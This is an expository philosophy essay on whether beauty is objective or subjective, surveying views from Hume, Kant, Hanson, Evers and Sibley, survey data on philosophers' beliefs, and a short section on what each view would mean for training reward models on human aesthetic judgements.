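# Whether aesthetic value is objective or subjective, and why it matters for specifying values to machines

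## What does it mean to ask whether beauty is objective?

Aesthetics is the branch of philosophy that studies beauty, ugliness and art. One of its oldest disputes is whether aesthetic value is objective or subjective. Aesthetic value is the worth a thing has for its beauty, ugliness and similar qualities, as opposed to its usefulness or moral worth, and philosophers often call all of this "beauty" for short. People who call beauty objective usually think that someone who calls Venice beautiful is making a claim about Venice that could be false, while people who call it subjective usually think the speaker is only registering how Venice strikes them. Many philosophers hold a view in between. The dispute used to matter mainly to philosophers and critics, but it now also matters to anyone who has to specify a machine's goals or who trains a machine on the judgements of people with different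 tastes.

"Objective" and "subjective" are slippery words, though, and people who seem to disagree about beauty are sometimes answering different questions.

### Liking, beauty and artistic merit

Suppose two friends share a bottle of wine from the Canary Islands, and only one of them enjoys it. Neither thinks the other has made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) takes this example from Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, and contrasts it with another case. If one of the friends gets no pleasure from Shakespeare's sonnets, the other is likely to see a failing in the lack of pleasure itself, as well as in what the friend says about the poems. On this account, judging a thing beautiful involves claiming to be correct, so that anyone who judges the opposite is mistaken, while merely liking it involves no such claim.

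Food is a less clear case, because a good cook knows what tastes good and can be wrong about it. But the cook is judging what will please a normal human palate. Someone with very odd tastes is unusual but not at fault, and it makes little sense to suppose that most of humanity is wrong about what tastes nice. People do suppose, or at least allow, that most of humanity is wrong about what is beautiful.

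This describes what people are doing when they call something beautiful. It doesn't show that beauty is objective, because they might be claiming a correctness that nobody can have. Some experimental philosophers have asked ordinary people directly and doubt that they even make this claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that survey answers about correctness are a poor guide to how people actually judge. Andow (2022) found in further studies that ordinary thinking allows for correctness more than earlier results had suggested, though perhaps only relative to very specific circumstances of judgement.

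Judging something to be a good work of art is also different from judging it to be beautiful. Artistic merit is how good a thing is as a work of art. *Moral Realism, Aesthetic Realism, and the Asymmetry Claim* (Louise Hanson, 2018) points out that many philosophers think a thing can have artistic merit without beauty, or beauty without artistic merit. A pretty landscape painting may be poor art, and a great painting of a massacre need not be beautiful. Mountains can be beautiful but are not works of art. So someone could be an objectivist about artistic merit but not about beauty, or the other way round. If experienced critics agree that a novel is a masterpiece, that is some evidence about artistic merit, but it takes a further step to conclude anything about beauty.

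### Three conditions for full objectivity

Hanson gives an exact statement of what full objectivity would take. Her word for it is "realism", which she defines for any subject matter by three conditions. For beauty they come to this:

1. Statements about beauty are attempts to state facts.
2. There really are such facts.
3. The facts are independent of (i) the attitudes that actual observers have, (ii) the attitudes that actual observers would have under ideal conditions, and (iii) the attitudes that ideal observers would have under ideal conditions.

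These attitudes are responses such as pleasure and admiration. An ideal observer is an imaginary judge who has, for example, all the relevant information and no prejudices.

*Robust objectivism* is the view that beauty meets all three conditions. Philosophers who work on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true, often call it aesthetic realism. On this view, to use Hanson's example, Venice would be beautiful even if nobody admired it, and even if ideal observers felt nothing when they saw it. Observers can at best detect its beauty, however good they are. Hanson adds that one must describe the ideal observers in nonaesthetic terms. If an ideal observer is defined as someone who always gets beauty right, their verdicts will match the facts by definition, and the match will be uninformative.

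*Expressivists* reject the first condition. They think that calling Venice beautiful voices an attitude, which is closer to applauding than to reporting. *Error theorists* accept the first condition but reject the second. They think that everyone who calls Venice beautiful is trying to state a fact and failing, because there are no such facts. Both views are better known from ethics, where A. J. Ayer defended a version of expressivism and J. L. Mackie defended error theory. Hanson notes that both thought their views extended easily to beauty.

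*Subjectivists*, in the simplest version of the view, accept both conditions but disagree with the robust objectivist about clause (i). They think the responses of the person judging a thing determine whether it is beautiful. If Venice delights one visitor and bores another, it is beautiful for the first and not for the second, and the bored visitor has not missed anything.

*Moderate objectivists* think that the bored visitor may well have missed something. They hold that judgements of beauty can be mistaken, but that the standard for correctness rests on human responses under good conditions. The visitor may have been tired, in a hurry, or too new to old cities to notice much. Since no one person's present reaction settles the matter, moderate objectivists keep clause (i). They give up clause (ii) or clause (iii), depending on whether they appeal to real people in better circumstances or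 to imaginary perfect judges. On some readings, David Hume's appeal to the verdict of good critics is a view of this kind.

Many philosophers state such views in terms of *response-dependence*. A property is response-dependent if having it consists in being disposed to produce a certain response in certain observers under certain conditions. Nauseating smells are a clear case, because being nauseating is nothing more than tending to make people feel sick. Subjectivism fits the same pattern, with the person judging as the only observer who counts. Subjectivists and moderate objectivists differ over whose responses matter and in what circumstances.

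The three conditions sort views by how far they make beauty depend on minds, not by whether there is one right answer for everybody, though people often confuse the two. Suppose someone thinks a piece of music is beautiful for a given listener if that listener would love it after knowing it for a year. On this view, a listener's first impression can be wrong, but two listeners could reach opposite judgments after a year and both be right. The view falls somewhere between subjectivism and moderate objectivism, and it is not obviously silly. It shows that whether people can be mistaken about beauty is a separate question from whether they all answer to the same standard.

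Nearly everyone can also accept a much weaker kind of independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, thinking a thing beautiful does not make it beautiful. Even a subjectivist can agree. A man who is bored throughout an opera might sincerely declare it beautiful because he thinks cultivated people must find it so. He has misjudged it by the subjectivist's own test, because that test is his response to the opera, and he was only bored.

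Robust objectivists can accept some connections between beauty and minds. Hanson observes that moral realists readily accept that a sharp remark was wrong because it hurt someone, so its wrongness depends on a feeling. Similarly, part of a letter's beauty might depend on the writer's tenderness. But the third condition does rule out the view that the letter's beauty *consists in* somebody's admiring it, or in the fact that an ideal reader would.

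The hardest case is the claim that a thing is beautiful if and only if it is fitting to admire it. This claim rests beauty on attitudes if the thing is beautiful *because* admiration is fitting. But a robust objectivist can accept the same claim and hold that admiration is fitting because the thing is beautiful. For this reason, Hanson allows that the bare "if and only if" looks compatible with realism. So two philosophers might agree about which objects are beautiful, and about what the best judges would say of each, and still disagree about whether beauty is robustly objective, because they disagree about which fact explains the other.

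The word "realist" is also confusing. Many aestheticians apply it to anyone who accepts the first two conditions, while others also require independence, but only in a mild form. In the loosest usage, someone who thinks beauty consists only in the responses people actually have is a realist, because there are facts about those responses. A metaethicist would call the same person an anti-realist. Hanson argues that philosophers have poor grounds for taking realism seriously about morality but not about beauty, yet she concedes that robust objectivism about beauty has few supporters, if any. She describes the orthodox position in aesthetics as a response-dependence account with some explanation of how judgements can still be correct or incorrect.

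### What philosophers believe

Academic philosophers are closely divided on whether aesthetic value is objective or subjective. In October and November 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 of them to take a survey for PhilPapers, an online database of philosophy, and 1,785 completed it. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 43.53% of the 1,700 who answered the question on aesthetic value accepted or leaned towards "objective", 40.59% accepted or leaned towards "subjective", and 22.65% were classed as "other". The total exceeds 100% because respondents could endorse both answers. 40.18% endorsed only "objective" and 37.18% only "subjective". On the parallel question about ethics, 62.07% of 1,719 respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism.

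The lead for "objective" is small. Men and philosophers in some specialisms had answered at higher rates than others, and when *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) adjusted for this, the lead shrank to about one percentage point. The paper also compared the 2020 survey with one from 2009, using only comparable departments. In that group "objective" fell from 41.0% to 37.8% and "subjective" rose from 34.5% to 38.1%, putting "subjective" slightly ahead. Philosophers who took part in both years did not move towards "subjective", which suggests that the change came more from new people entering the departments than from philosophers changing their minds.

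A bigger problem is that the question offered "objective" and "subjective" as answers without defining either. A moderate objectivist could reasonably choose "objective", because judgements of beauty can be mistaken, or "subjective", because the standard rests on the responses of human subjects. Some respondents evidently liked neither word, and 25 wrote in "intersubjective".

Leaving aside "other" answers, Bourget and Chalmers found that 75.0% of aestheticians favoured "objective", against 52.6% of other respondents. But Hanson reports that the vast majority of aestheticians stop short of robust objectivism, the view that beauty would remain even if every possible observer were indifferent to it. If she is right, most of that 75% must have meant something more moderate by "objective", and presumably so did many of the non-specialists. The survey is therefore decent evidence that many philosophers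 think people can be wrong about beauty, but very weak evidence about how many are robust objectivists.

In metaethics, "moral realism" is a technical term that commonly includes independence from attitudes, while "objective" has no such fixed meaning. If respondents used the terms in those ways, the gap of about 18 points understates how much readier philosophers are to be realists about morality than about beauty. The two views are correlated (0.49), but 1,067 respondents favoured moral realism and only 740 favoured objective aesthetic value, so at least 327 moral realists did not call beauty objective.

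### Why the designer of a machine needs an answer

*Value specification* is the task of setting what an AI system is to aim at. A designer can try to write the aim down, or can use *value learning*, in which the system infers the aim from human choices, ratings or statements. One common tool for value learning is a *reward model*. Engineers train this model on human judgements until it can score outputs, then use its scores to train another model. For example, if people pick the more beautiful picture in pairs of pictures, a reward model can learn to predict their picks, and the engineers can then train an image generator to produce pictures that score well.

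Suppose that the reward model scores a garish sunset above a quiet photograph of a winter field, because most of the raters preferred the sunset. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on which view of beauty is true. A subjectivist would say nothing has, as long as the scores match what the raters felt, though the designer must still decide what to do for people who feel differently. A moderate objectivist would treat the ratings as evidence about a standard that the raters may have failed to meet, so the designer has to ask how long they looked and how many photographs they had seen before. A robust objectivist would worry that even a perfect prediction of the best human judges could be wrong, and would need some reason to think that human responses detect beauty at all. An error theorist would tell the designer to drop the word "beautiful" and name an aim that exists, such as enjoyment.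 An expressivist would say that there is no fact here for the system to learn and that the designer is choosing whose attitudes to promote. Any machine will probably have to learn from people's opinions, whichever view is true, but a subjectivist and an objectivist could still disagree about whose opinions to collect and when to overrule them, and so could build different machines.

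## Why think that beauty depends on the beholder?

The most familiar reason for thinking that beauty depends on the beholder is that beautiful things please people, and people seem to find out what is beautiful by noticing what pleases them. Philosophers have also argued from the nature of colour and sound, and from scientists' apparent success in explaining human taste without mentioning beauty. Many people argue from disagreement as well, but that raises problems of its own. All these arguments are against robust objectivism. Proving subjectivism takes a further step, because moderate objectivists reject both views, though people often take these arguments to prove it as well.

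### The argument from pleasure

1. People judge a thing beautiful on the basis of the pleasure they feel in it.
2. If people judge whether a thing has some quality on the basis of a feeling, then having that quality consists in producing the feeling.
3. So being beautiful consists in producing pleasure.

The first premise is a little too strong. Someone might call a building beautiful without having seen it, because a friend with good taste says so or because the architect's other buildings were all beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows for such cases but argues that they rest indirectly on felt pleasure, since the friend, or somebody, must have enjoyed looking.

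People who accept the premise often point out that you can't judge a thing's beauty from a description alone. If you tell someone that a painting is impressionist, mostly blue, and shows three figures outdoors, it would be strange for them to reply that it's beautiful. Perhaps this is because judging beauty requires feeling pleasure, and the description gives none. Hanson has a simpler explanation. Nobody can judge a thing without being aware of the features that matter, and the description doesn't tell you what the painting looks like. Moral judgement has the same requirement, though different features matter. You usually can't tell from a photograph of Betty tripping someone up whether she did wrong, because it doesn't show whether she meant to. So the need to look is weaker evidence for the premise than it first seems.

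Another test is whether it makes sense to say "It's beautiful but I don't like it." Hanson thinks it does, at least compared with "It's true but I don't believe it", which sounds absurd. Evers (2019), in *Aesthetic properties, mind-independence, and companions in guilt*, disagrees. A woman could sensibly say it of a vase she dislikes because it was a present from her former husband. But if she dislikes the very curves and colours that make her call it beautiful, the remark is close to a contradiction. Evers seems right about this narrower case. Pleasure is at least plausibly the usual basis for calling things beautiful, and the argument's first premise needs to claim little more than that.

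The second premise is much weaker. A climber may judge a ledge dangerous because it frightens her, but the danger consists in the chance that she will fall, and the ledge would be just as dangerous to a climber who felt no fear. A robust objectivist can likewise say that people detect beauty through pleasure, even though beauty does not consist in pleasure. As Hanson points out, objectivists can even accept that beauty reliably pleases anyone who is well placed to see it. Moral realists similarly accept that people tend to approve of good actions, without thinking that goodness consists in approval.

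Hanson discusses a shorter argument, which she calls "Pleasure". It starts from the claim that being beautiful *just is* giving pleasure to observers of a certain kind in certain conditions, and concludes that realism about beauty is false. The conclusion follows, but the starting claim is already a form of anti-realism, so a realist has no reason to grant it without further argument. Hanson finds a striking lack of such arguments given how popular the claim is. She also doesn't think the claim is obvious, though the weaker claim that beauty is often pleasant to experience may be.

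It is still unclear why anyone should trust pleasure as a detector of beauty. The climber can check her fear against the accident record, but people can check their pleasure against a thing's beauty only by consulting more pleasure, their own or other people's. In *Aesthetic non-naturalism*, Evers takes up this problem on behalf of the *non-naturalist*, who thinks that beauty is a mind-independent property of a kind the sciences do not study. Some philosophers say that aesthetic pleasure reveals beauty much as sight reveals shape. Evers thinks this may be promising, but it is controversial whether a pleasure can represent value at all. He prefers to rely on how the pleasure feels. Delight in a beautiful thing seems merited by the thing, whereas the pain of a stubbed toe is merely caused by hitting the furniture.

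That explains why people trust their pleasure in beautiful things, but not why they would be right to. The difference matters a good deal for the argument from explanation below.

### The argument from the senses

Hanson calls another argument "Dependence", and finds versions of it in the work of the philosophers W. D. Ross and Nick Zangwill. Slightly rearranged, it runs:

1. Beauty depends on sensory qualities such as colours and sounds.
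2. Colours and sounds depend on minds.
3. Anything that depends on something mind-dependent is mind-dependent too.
4. So beauty is mind-dependent.
5. So robust objectivism is false.

Philosophers dispute whether colours depend on minds, but there is an argument that they do. Zangwill, as Evers reports, imagines Martians to whom tomatoes look the way grass looks to us. He thinks we wouldn't say that the Martians are mistaken about tomatoes, which suggests that a tomato's colour depends partly on who is looking at it. Hanson grants the premise for the sake of argument and objects to another part of the reasoning.

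One fault is that some beautiful things have no colours or sounds to depend on. People call proofs, chess moves and scientific theories beautiful. One example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply all the primes on any finite list and add one, the result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so no finite list can be complete. The proof is equally beautiful in black ink, green ink or Braille. Even Thornhill, who approaches the subject from evolutionary psychology in *Darwinian Aesthetics Informs Traditional Aesthetics*, counts the beauty of ideas among its topics, alongside landscapes and scents. Mathematicians also call some clever and correct proofs ugly, so anyone who claims that they are speaking loosely, and only mean "clever" when they say "beautiful", would need an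 argument.

Stories are a less clean counterexample than proofs. Hanson suggests that a novel might be beautiful for the way its plot unfolds, regardless of how the page looks. Sedivy, in *Aesthetic Properties*, adds cases from visual art, including one from the philosopher Kendall Walton. He imagined a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", reliefs that all carry the pattern of Picasso's *Guernica* on surfaces moulded into different shapes. Picasso's flat canvas seems violent and full of movement to us, but it would seem bland or serene to people who expect the surface to bulge. Sedivy concludes that a work's aesthetic qualities don't depend only on its colours and shapes, and the example supports her. But neither example helps a robust objectivist much, because plots and artistic conventions depend on minds at least as much as colours do.

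Even if the argument is only about sunsets and melodies, its last step fails. Robust objectivists deny only that beauty depends on *attitudes* such as admiration, and they can accept that it is connected with minds in other ways. Hanson shows why this difference matters by applying the same argument to morality. If a sharp remark was wrong because it hurt someone, the argument would go, then its wrongness depends on something mental, so moral realism is false. Almost nobody thinks moral realism is that easy to refute, and if the argument fails for morality, it is hard to see why it should work for beauty.

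Moral realists have proposed several ways to separate harmless dependence on minds from the kind they deny. Hanson favours one from the philosopher David Enoch. Hurt feelings bear on whether a remark was wrong by being morally *relevant*, as a broken promise is, and this kind of dependence is harmless. The dependence would not be harmless if the remark were wrong merely because people disapprove of it. Hedonistic utilitarians think that the goodness of actions depends entirely on pleasure, but they can still be moral realists because they treat pleasure as the thing that matters morally, not as what decides which things matter. The orange of a sunset seems harmless by this test, because it is relevant to the sunset's beauty much as the hurt is relevant to the wrong. Anyone who wants to revive the argument needs a test that classes dependence on hurt feelings as harmless but not dependence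 on colours, and Hanson thinks that such a test would be hard to find.

If colours depend on minds, the argument does show something about sunsets. Evers notes that if a blue object looks green, the green look is what matters to its visual beauty. So a human and a Martian watching the same sunset may not be judging the same look, and both could be right if one calls it beautiful and the other calls it drab. A robust objectivist can accept this and still say that the look humans see is beautiful whatever anyone feels about it. The argument also doesn't help with the more usual dispute, in which two people have the same eyesight but one finds the sunset boring.

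Evers does see a problem here for objectivists. If beauty depends on looks, and looks depend on observers, it is hard to identify beauty with any ordinary physical property that exists independently of minds. This is one reason he thinks objectivists should be non-naturalists. But that commits them to an extra kind of property, which raises the question of whether it is needed.

### The argument from explanation

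1. Psychologists and biologists can explain why people find things beautiful without assuming that anything is beautiful independently of minds.
2. If someone can explain people's judgements on a subject without assuming that there are facts of the kind they seem to report, then nobody has reason to believe in those facts.
3. So nobody has reason to believe in mind-independent beauty.

Arguments of this kind build on the work of Ayer and Mackie, though neither relied on evolution. Both extended their views of morality to beauty. Ayer was an expressivist because he thought no observation could confirm or refute a moral sentence. Mackie defended error theory because he thought objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that detecting them would require an equally strange faculty.

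Part of Mackie's complaint is that moral demands are supposed to give you a reason to act regardless of what you want, and he doubted that such reasons exist. It is less clear that beauty makes demands. The philosopher Roger Scruton called it a platitude that a thing's beauty is always a reason to attend to it, but Evers does not find this obvious. If Evers is right, beauty may be somewhat less strange than moral obligation, though it would still be an odd property for a physical object to have.

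Evolution helps fill out the first premise. *Another Darwinian Aesthetics II* recounts that in the 1870s Charles Darwin noticed a "taste for beauty" in many kinds of animal and connected it with sexual selection, in which traits spread because they help an animal win mates. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, disagreed and thought beauty could only be a sign of health and fertility. On either account, a taste could spread because of its effects on reproduction, whether or not the things it favoured were beautiful in themselves.

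A causal story like this does not by itself discredit a belief, because, as Nguyen points out in *Debunking Taste*, many stories about where a belief came from are compatible with its being accurate. To debunk a belief, one has to show that it came from a process with no particular connection to the truth. Eyesight evolved too, but an ancestor who failed to see cliffs would have left fewer descendants, so evolution favoured accurate eyes. It did not favour accurate taste in the same way, because an ancestor drawn to green valleys would have eaten well whether or not green valleys are beautiful.

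Philosophers have mostly discussed this argument in connection with morality. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, describes Sharon Street and Richard Joyce as arguing that our moral beliefs are systematically unjustified if moral realism is true. Pellegrino (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Normative Realism*, sets out a version that covers most beliefs about what is good or what people ought to do, though he doesn't think it a real threat to realists. The challenge for realists is to explain how beliefs that evolution shaped so heavily could match facts independent of anyone's attitudes. For beauty, suppose there were intelligent creatures descended from vultures, who found a rotting carcass as lovely as humans find a meadow. A robust objectivist presumably thinks that at most one species is right. But each species relies on its pleasure, and each got its pleasures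 from what its ancestors needed to eat, so if humans are the ones who see beauty correctly, that looks like luck.

The first premise has some gaps. Evers grants that a sense of beauty might have been useful, but asks why it would come with an impression that beauty is *objective*. The parallel question about morality is easier to answer, because people who see rules as authoritative may cooperate better. The suggestions for beauty are more speculative. Perhaps it helped to see signs of health as valuable in themselves, or communities held together better around objects that everyone took to be objectively beautiful. The impression might also be left over from a general capacity for making value judgements. It is also not obvious how enjoying Euclid's proof would have helped anyone reproduce, though the enjoyment may be a by-product of more useful pleasures, such as seeing a pattern.

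These gaps probably don't save robust objectivism. Evers isn't sure that beauty seems objective. He wouldn't call a judgement true if it contradicted his own, but the people who make such judgements don't strike him as mistaken. If that is the normal experience, there is less to explain. More importantly, the non-naturalist in Evers's later paper thinks that beauty has no causal role. This more or less concedes the first premise, because something with no causal role cannot be among the causes of anyone's delight, however incomplete the present science is.

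So the argument depends mostly on its second premise, and the usual reply is that this premise would count against other values too. Evolution can plausibly explain why people think that agony is bad and that parents should look after their children. If such an explanation removes any reason to believe in beauty, it also removes any reason to believe in these values. The premise may even undermine itself, because it is a claim about what people have *reason* to believe, and someone who rejects every norm that plays no part in explaining people's judgements will have trouble keeping that one. Evers thinks that morality, self-interest, the standards for belief, beauty and even serious talk about food have so much in common that we should be objectivists about all of them or none.

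This reply works well against anyone who readily accepts objective moral values but dismisses objective beauty as superfluous. It is much weaker against anyone who doubts both, and a comparison with food weakens it further. The philosopher Don Loeb observed that many supposed signs of moral facts, such as the way people argue and claim knowledge, are also present when people discuss cooking. One could conclude that there are mind-independent facts about which soup is best, but it is at least as reasonable to conclude that the signs prove very little. Loeb was unsure, and Evers thinks that objectivism about food is more plausible than it first appears. In his 2019 paper, Evers had thought moral objectivism more defensible than objectivism about beauty, because people are readier to say that their moral opponents are mistaken. If that earlier view was right, some of these values may be objective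 while others are not.

Another reply is that Monument Valley's beauty is more certain than the second premise. Evers sets this out as an argument modelled on G. E. Moore's defence of common sense: it is a fact that Monument Valley is beautiful, so there is at least one aesthetic fact. That is quite a good answer to an error theorist. But a subjectivist who enjoys looking at Monument Valley also thinks it is beautiful, so the argument doesn't show that its beauty is independent of minds. Sedivy describes each side as trying to place the burden of proof on the other. Non-realists say that we shouldn't posit properties without need, and realists say that talk of beauty is too entrenched in human life to discard without a better account of it. The realists' point seems fair, but most people wouldn't miss anything that we would have to discard if beauty consisted in human responses.

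### How far the arguments go towards subjectivism

If the argument from explanation succeeds, it counts against robust objectivism but not against moderate objectivism. Moderate objectivists need only human responses, which everyone agrees exist, and some way of saying which responses count. Some people even use evolution to argue against subjectivism. In The Marginalian's *Denis Dutton's Provocative Darwinian Theory of Beauty* (2010), the philosopher Denis Dutton emphatically denies that beauty is in the eye of the beholder, because he thinks we inherited our reactions to music, images and the night sky from our ancestors. That inheritance doesn't show that beauty is independent of minds, if that is what he means. But it does suggest that a person's passing reaction may be a poor guide to what humans, or even that person, would enjoy in better conditions.

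Street and some other debunkers think their argument favours theories on which value depends on responses, including subjectivism. *Evolutionary Debunking, Realism and Anthropocentric Metasemantics* objects that this confuses what a word refers to with how it came to refer to it. People first identified gold by its colour and shine, but gold is an element, and being gold doesn't consist in looking yellow to anyone. "Beautiful" might likewise have got its meaning through human pleasure and still name something that doesn't consist in pleasure. *The Evolutionary Debunker* defends a related view called Sentimental Realism, on which facts about value are fully objective although our concepts of them are essentially tied to emotions. So the debunking argument doesn't strictly refute robust objectivism. But chemists eventually discovered what gold is by methods that didn't depend on its appeal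 to people, and nobody has suggested a comparable method for beauty.

Some arguments also debunk particular tastes by pointing to class or upbringing instead of evolution, but these count against subjectivism, if anything. Nguyen imagines a populist who says that experts love difficult art because it keeps the lower classes out, and an expert who replies that corporations have trained the public to love simple art. Both could be right. But if they mean that the other's sincere love fails to track what is really good, they assume that there is something to track. A subjectivist can't make this criticism, because she thinks sincere delight makes a thing beautiful for the person who feels it, whatever its cause. Nguyen thinks such arguments work best against people's dismissals of art. Learning that you love opera because of your upbringing probably won't stop you loving it, and perhaps shouldn't,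 but it may show that you had no good grounds for thinking rap worthless.

Of the three arguments, only the one from pleasure supports subjectivism over moderate objectivism. Suppose a woman has looked carefully at a painting and gets no pleasure from it, though she knows every expert loves it. If "beautiful" meant "pleasing to ideal judges", she would have excellent evidence that the painting is beautiful and should have no trouble believing it. Evers thinks this belief would be bizarre, which suggests that the pleasure involved in judging beauty has to be her own. That fits subjectivism and expressivism equally well. But she might also think the painting must be beautiful in some way she can't yet see, and go back to look again, which would make little sense if her lack of pleasure had already determined that it wasn't beautiful.

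## Why think that some judgements of beauty are correct and others mistaken?

The woman who goes back to a painting that bored her is allowing that her first verdict could have been wrong. Many philosophers think she is right to allow this. They point out that some verdicts on art seem absurd, that people sometimes come to think their own earlier verdicts were mistaken, and that critics can give reasons for their verdicts. These points support moderate objectivism at least as well as robust objectivism. Another argument compares beauty with morality and, if it works, supports robust objectivism in particular.

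### Clear cases

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume describes an argument that sounds like common sense. If a thousand people hold different opinions about a matter of fact, only one of the opinions is true, but if they have different feelings about a poem, none of the feelings is false, because a feeling doesn't claim anything about the poem. On this view, if beauty exists only in the observer's mind, arguing about what is really beautiful is as pointless as arguing about what is really sweet.

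Hume then observes that people accept the principle that all tastes are equal only when the works they are comparing are nearly equal in quality. He compares John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, with John Milton, who wrote *Paradise Lost*. Someone who thought them equal in genius and elegance would seem as extravagant, he says, as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. Nobody would think this person had an interesting and unusual taste.

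Evers quotes the philosopher Malcolm Budd, who compares Bach's *Art of Fugue* with a few notes that Budd threw together in a minute and called *Better Than the Art of Fugue*. Budd thinks it would be absurd to doubt that Bach's piece is better, because it has admirable qualities that his own lacks, and his own has nothing to make up for them.

Hume's second pair gives a reason for caution. He thought it just as absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison, but Bunyan's *Pilgrim's Progress* is now a classic, and many readers would put Bunyan first. So a well-read person can find a verdict absurd when it isn't. This doesn't show that judgements of beauty can't be mistaken, since one natural description of the case is that Hume was wrong.

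A subjectivist also has a simple explanation of why the clear cases seem so clear. Nobody would seriously say that sawdust tastes better than bread, because human palates are much alike. When nearly everyone responds in the same way, anyone who claims to respond differently will seem to be joking or lying. So the test case is a sincere listener who pays full attention to both pieces and gets more delight from Budd's notes than from Bach's. An objectivist has to say that she is mistaken. Many people will agree, but their intuition is about a very strange listener, and it carries less weight than the intuition that nobody sane would prefer Budd's notes.

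It is also unclear how many people share the intuition. Evers cites Florian Cova's overview of studies in which the vast majority of lay people denied that judgements of beauty and artistic merit are objective. Evers points out that many of these studies asked about beauty alongside scientific facts, which may have prompted people to theorise, and that people can treat some judgements as mistaken without endorsing a theory that says they are. That is fair, but refusing to agree with someone isn't the same as thinking them mistaken. If your neighbour calls his new wallpaper beautiful and you find it very ugly, it would be dishonest to reply "That's true." It would be equally dishonest to say so when he calls a roller coaster fun and you hated it, even though you needn't think he is mistaken.

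*Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* (2009) goes further and denies that people have any rational basis even for comparing works, including works of very similar kinds, because the qualities they want to compare have no common measure. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to rank Bach above Mozart. It is less of one for Budd, who chose a rival with no admirable qualities to weigh against Bach's. But somebody still has to judge that Bach's qualities are the admirable ones, and a subjectivist will say that this judgement, like any other, rests on the listener's responses.

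### Changing one's mind

People also change their minds about beauty, and they often think their earlier judgement was wrong. Someone who hated coffee as a child and now drinks it every morning doesn't usually think that the child made a mistake. But someone who once found Bach's fugues monotonous, and now hears several voices taking up the same tune in turn, is likely to say that she had missed something in the music.

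People usually give more public examples. According to the familiar stories, few people admired Van Gogh's paintings in his lifetime, and the first audience of Stravinsky's ballet *The Rite of Spring* jeered. Even if these stories are accurate, they are weaker evidence than one listener's change of mind, because the later admirers may just have been a new generation with different tastes.

Hume gives reasons for trusting the later verdict. He says that a first reading involves "a flutter or hurry of thought", in which you can't yet tell how the parts of a work fit together, so you should read anything important more than once before judging it. Practice with other works of the same kind also helps. He thinks reputations also become more reliable with time. A bad poet can be fashionable for a while because powerful people praise him, and envious rivals can hold back a good one, but both effects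 wear off. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased readers in Paris and London, despite changes of religion, government and language.

The obvious objection is that taste changed without anyone discovering anything. People come to dislike the clothes they wore twenty years ago, then like them again when they come back into fashion. Each time, they feel that their earlier taste was wrong, so that feeling is not good evidence of a mistake. Repetition might also increase liking by itself, a possibility that psychologists have tested with paintings. If it does, rereading Homer could make people admire him more whether or not he deserved it.

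Objectivists can reply that the listener is in a better position than the owner of the trousers, because she can say what she had missed. She hadn't noticed that the tune came back upside down. Suppose you think a work is bad and then find out that your friends admire it. This may well make you doubt your opinion, and Evers thinks the best explanation is that you suspect you have overlooked some feature of the work. If you then find the feature and it doesn't impress you, you can reasonably keep your opinion. So people seem to check their judgements against the work itself, and to use other people's reactions mostly as a hint about where to look.

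That gives a decent test for telling a discovery from a mere change of taste, and some changes of mind pass it. But the listener discovered that the tune came back upside down, which a subjectivist can accept as an ordinary fact about the music. The claim that the fugue was beautiful all along goes beyond that fact. A subjectivist who counts only the responses people have once they have noticed what there is to notice could even accept that her first verdict was mistaken, and still deny that every such listener has to agree with her new one. The argument from revision therefore counts against little more than the simplest kind of subjectivism, on which whatever you feel now settles the matter.

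### How critics give reasons

Critics are good at pointing out what others have missed, and the most influential account of how they do it is Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959). Sibley divides remarks about art into two kinds. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that a painting is mostly blue and green or that a novel has many characters. But it takes taste to tell that a painting is serene or lacks balance, or that a poem is tightly knit. Sibley uses "taste" to mean an ability to notice things, not a set of likes and dislikes. He calls words that take taste to apply *aesthetic terms*, and "beautiful" is one of them.

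Aesthetic qualities depend on plain ones. If a vase is delicate, it is delicate because of its particular colours and curves, and we can ask which features make it so. One might therefore expect a rule that leads from the plain features to the delicacy. Sibley thinks there can't be one, and he argues for this by comparing aesthetic terms with several other kinds of word:

- "Square" has a strict definition. Anything with four equal sides and four right angles is square, and nothing else is.
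- "Intelligent" has no strict definition, but some features count towards it and never against it, such as being good at chess. If someone has enough of them, you can't deny that she is intelligent.
- "Contract" applies when there has been an offer and an acceptance, unless something such as fraud or duress cancels them. If you know that nothing of the kind happened, you know there is a contract.

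"Delicate" doesn't work in any of these ways. Slimness, pale colour and gentle curves are typical of delicate things, but they are equally typical of insipid, anaemic or washed-out things. However long someone described a vase in these terms, you could still wonder whether it was delicate. More precise names for its colours and shapes wouldn't help. A regular metre can make one poem powerful and another monotonous, and the shade that makes one picture delicate may spoil another. The effect depends on the exact combination of features, and a slight change might make all the difference, so nothing follows from the presence of any one feature.

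Sibley allows some exceptions. Plain features can rule a quality out. For example, a picture consisting of two very pale bars on a fawn ground can't be garish. A few descriptions may even be enough to establish a quality, such as a description of a face with one rheumy eye, no other eye, a twisted mouth and a nose covered in warts. But these are rare, and he doesn't think a rule ever gives anyone a grasp of the quality itself. He imagines a man without taste who studies what people call delicate and works out some generalisations. The man would often say the right thing, but he would be guessing, and a small change in an object could make his guess wrong. If someone gave him a plausible explanation of why a clumsy vase was delicate, he might not notice anything wrong.

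So when a critic gives reasons, she is trying to get you to see the beauty, not to deduce it from premises. She may point to plain features that you overlooked, such as the tiny figure of Icarus in Bruegel's painting of his fall, or the ploughman who carries on working without noticing. She may also name the quality she wants you to see, use metaphors, ask you to imagine the yellow a little lighter, repeat herself in slightly different words, or sweep her arm through the air to show how a line moves. Often it works, and you see a tension or a stillness in the picture that you hadn't seen before. This is hard to explain if calling a picture beautiful only reports how one feels. Although you can't talk someone into seeing that a book is brown, Sibley thinks you can talk them into seeing that a vase is graceful, and to both of you the grace seems to have been there already.

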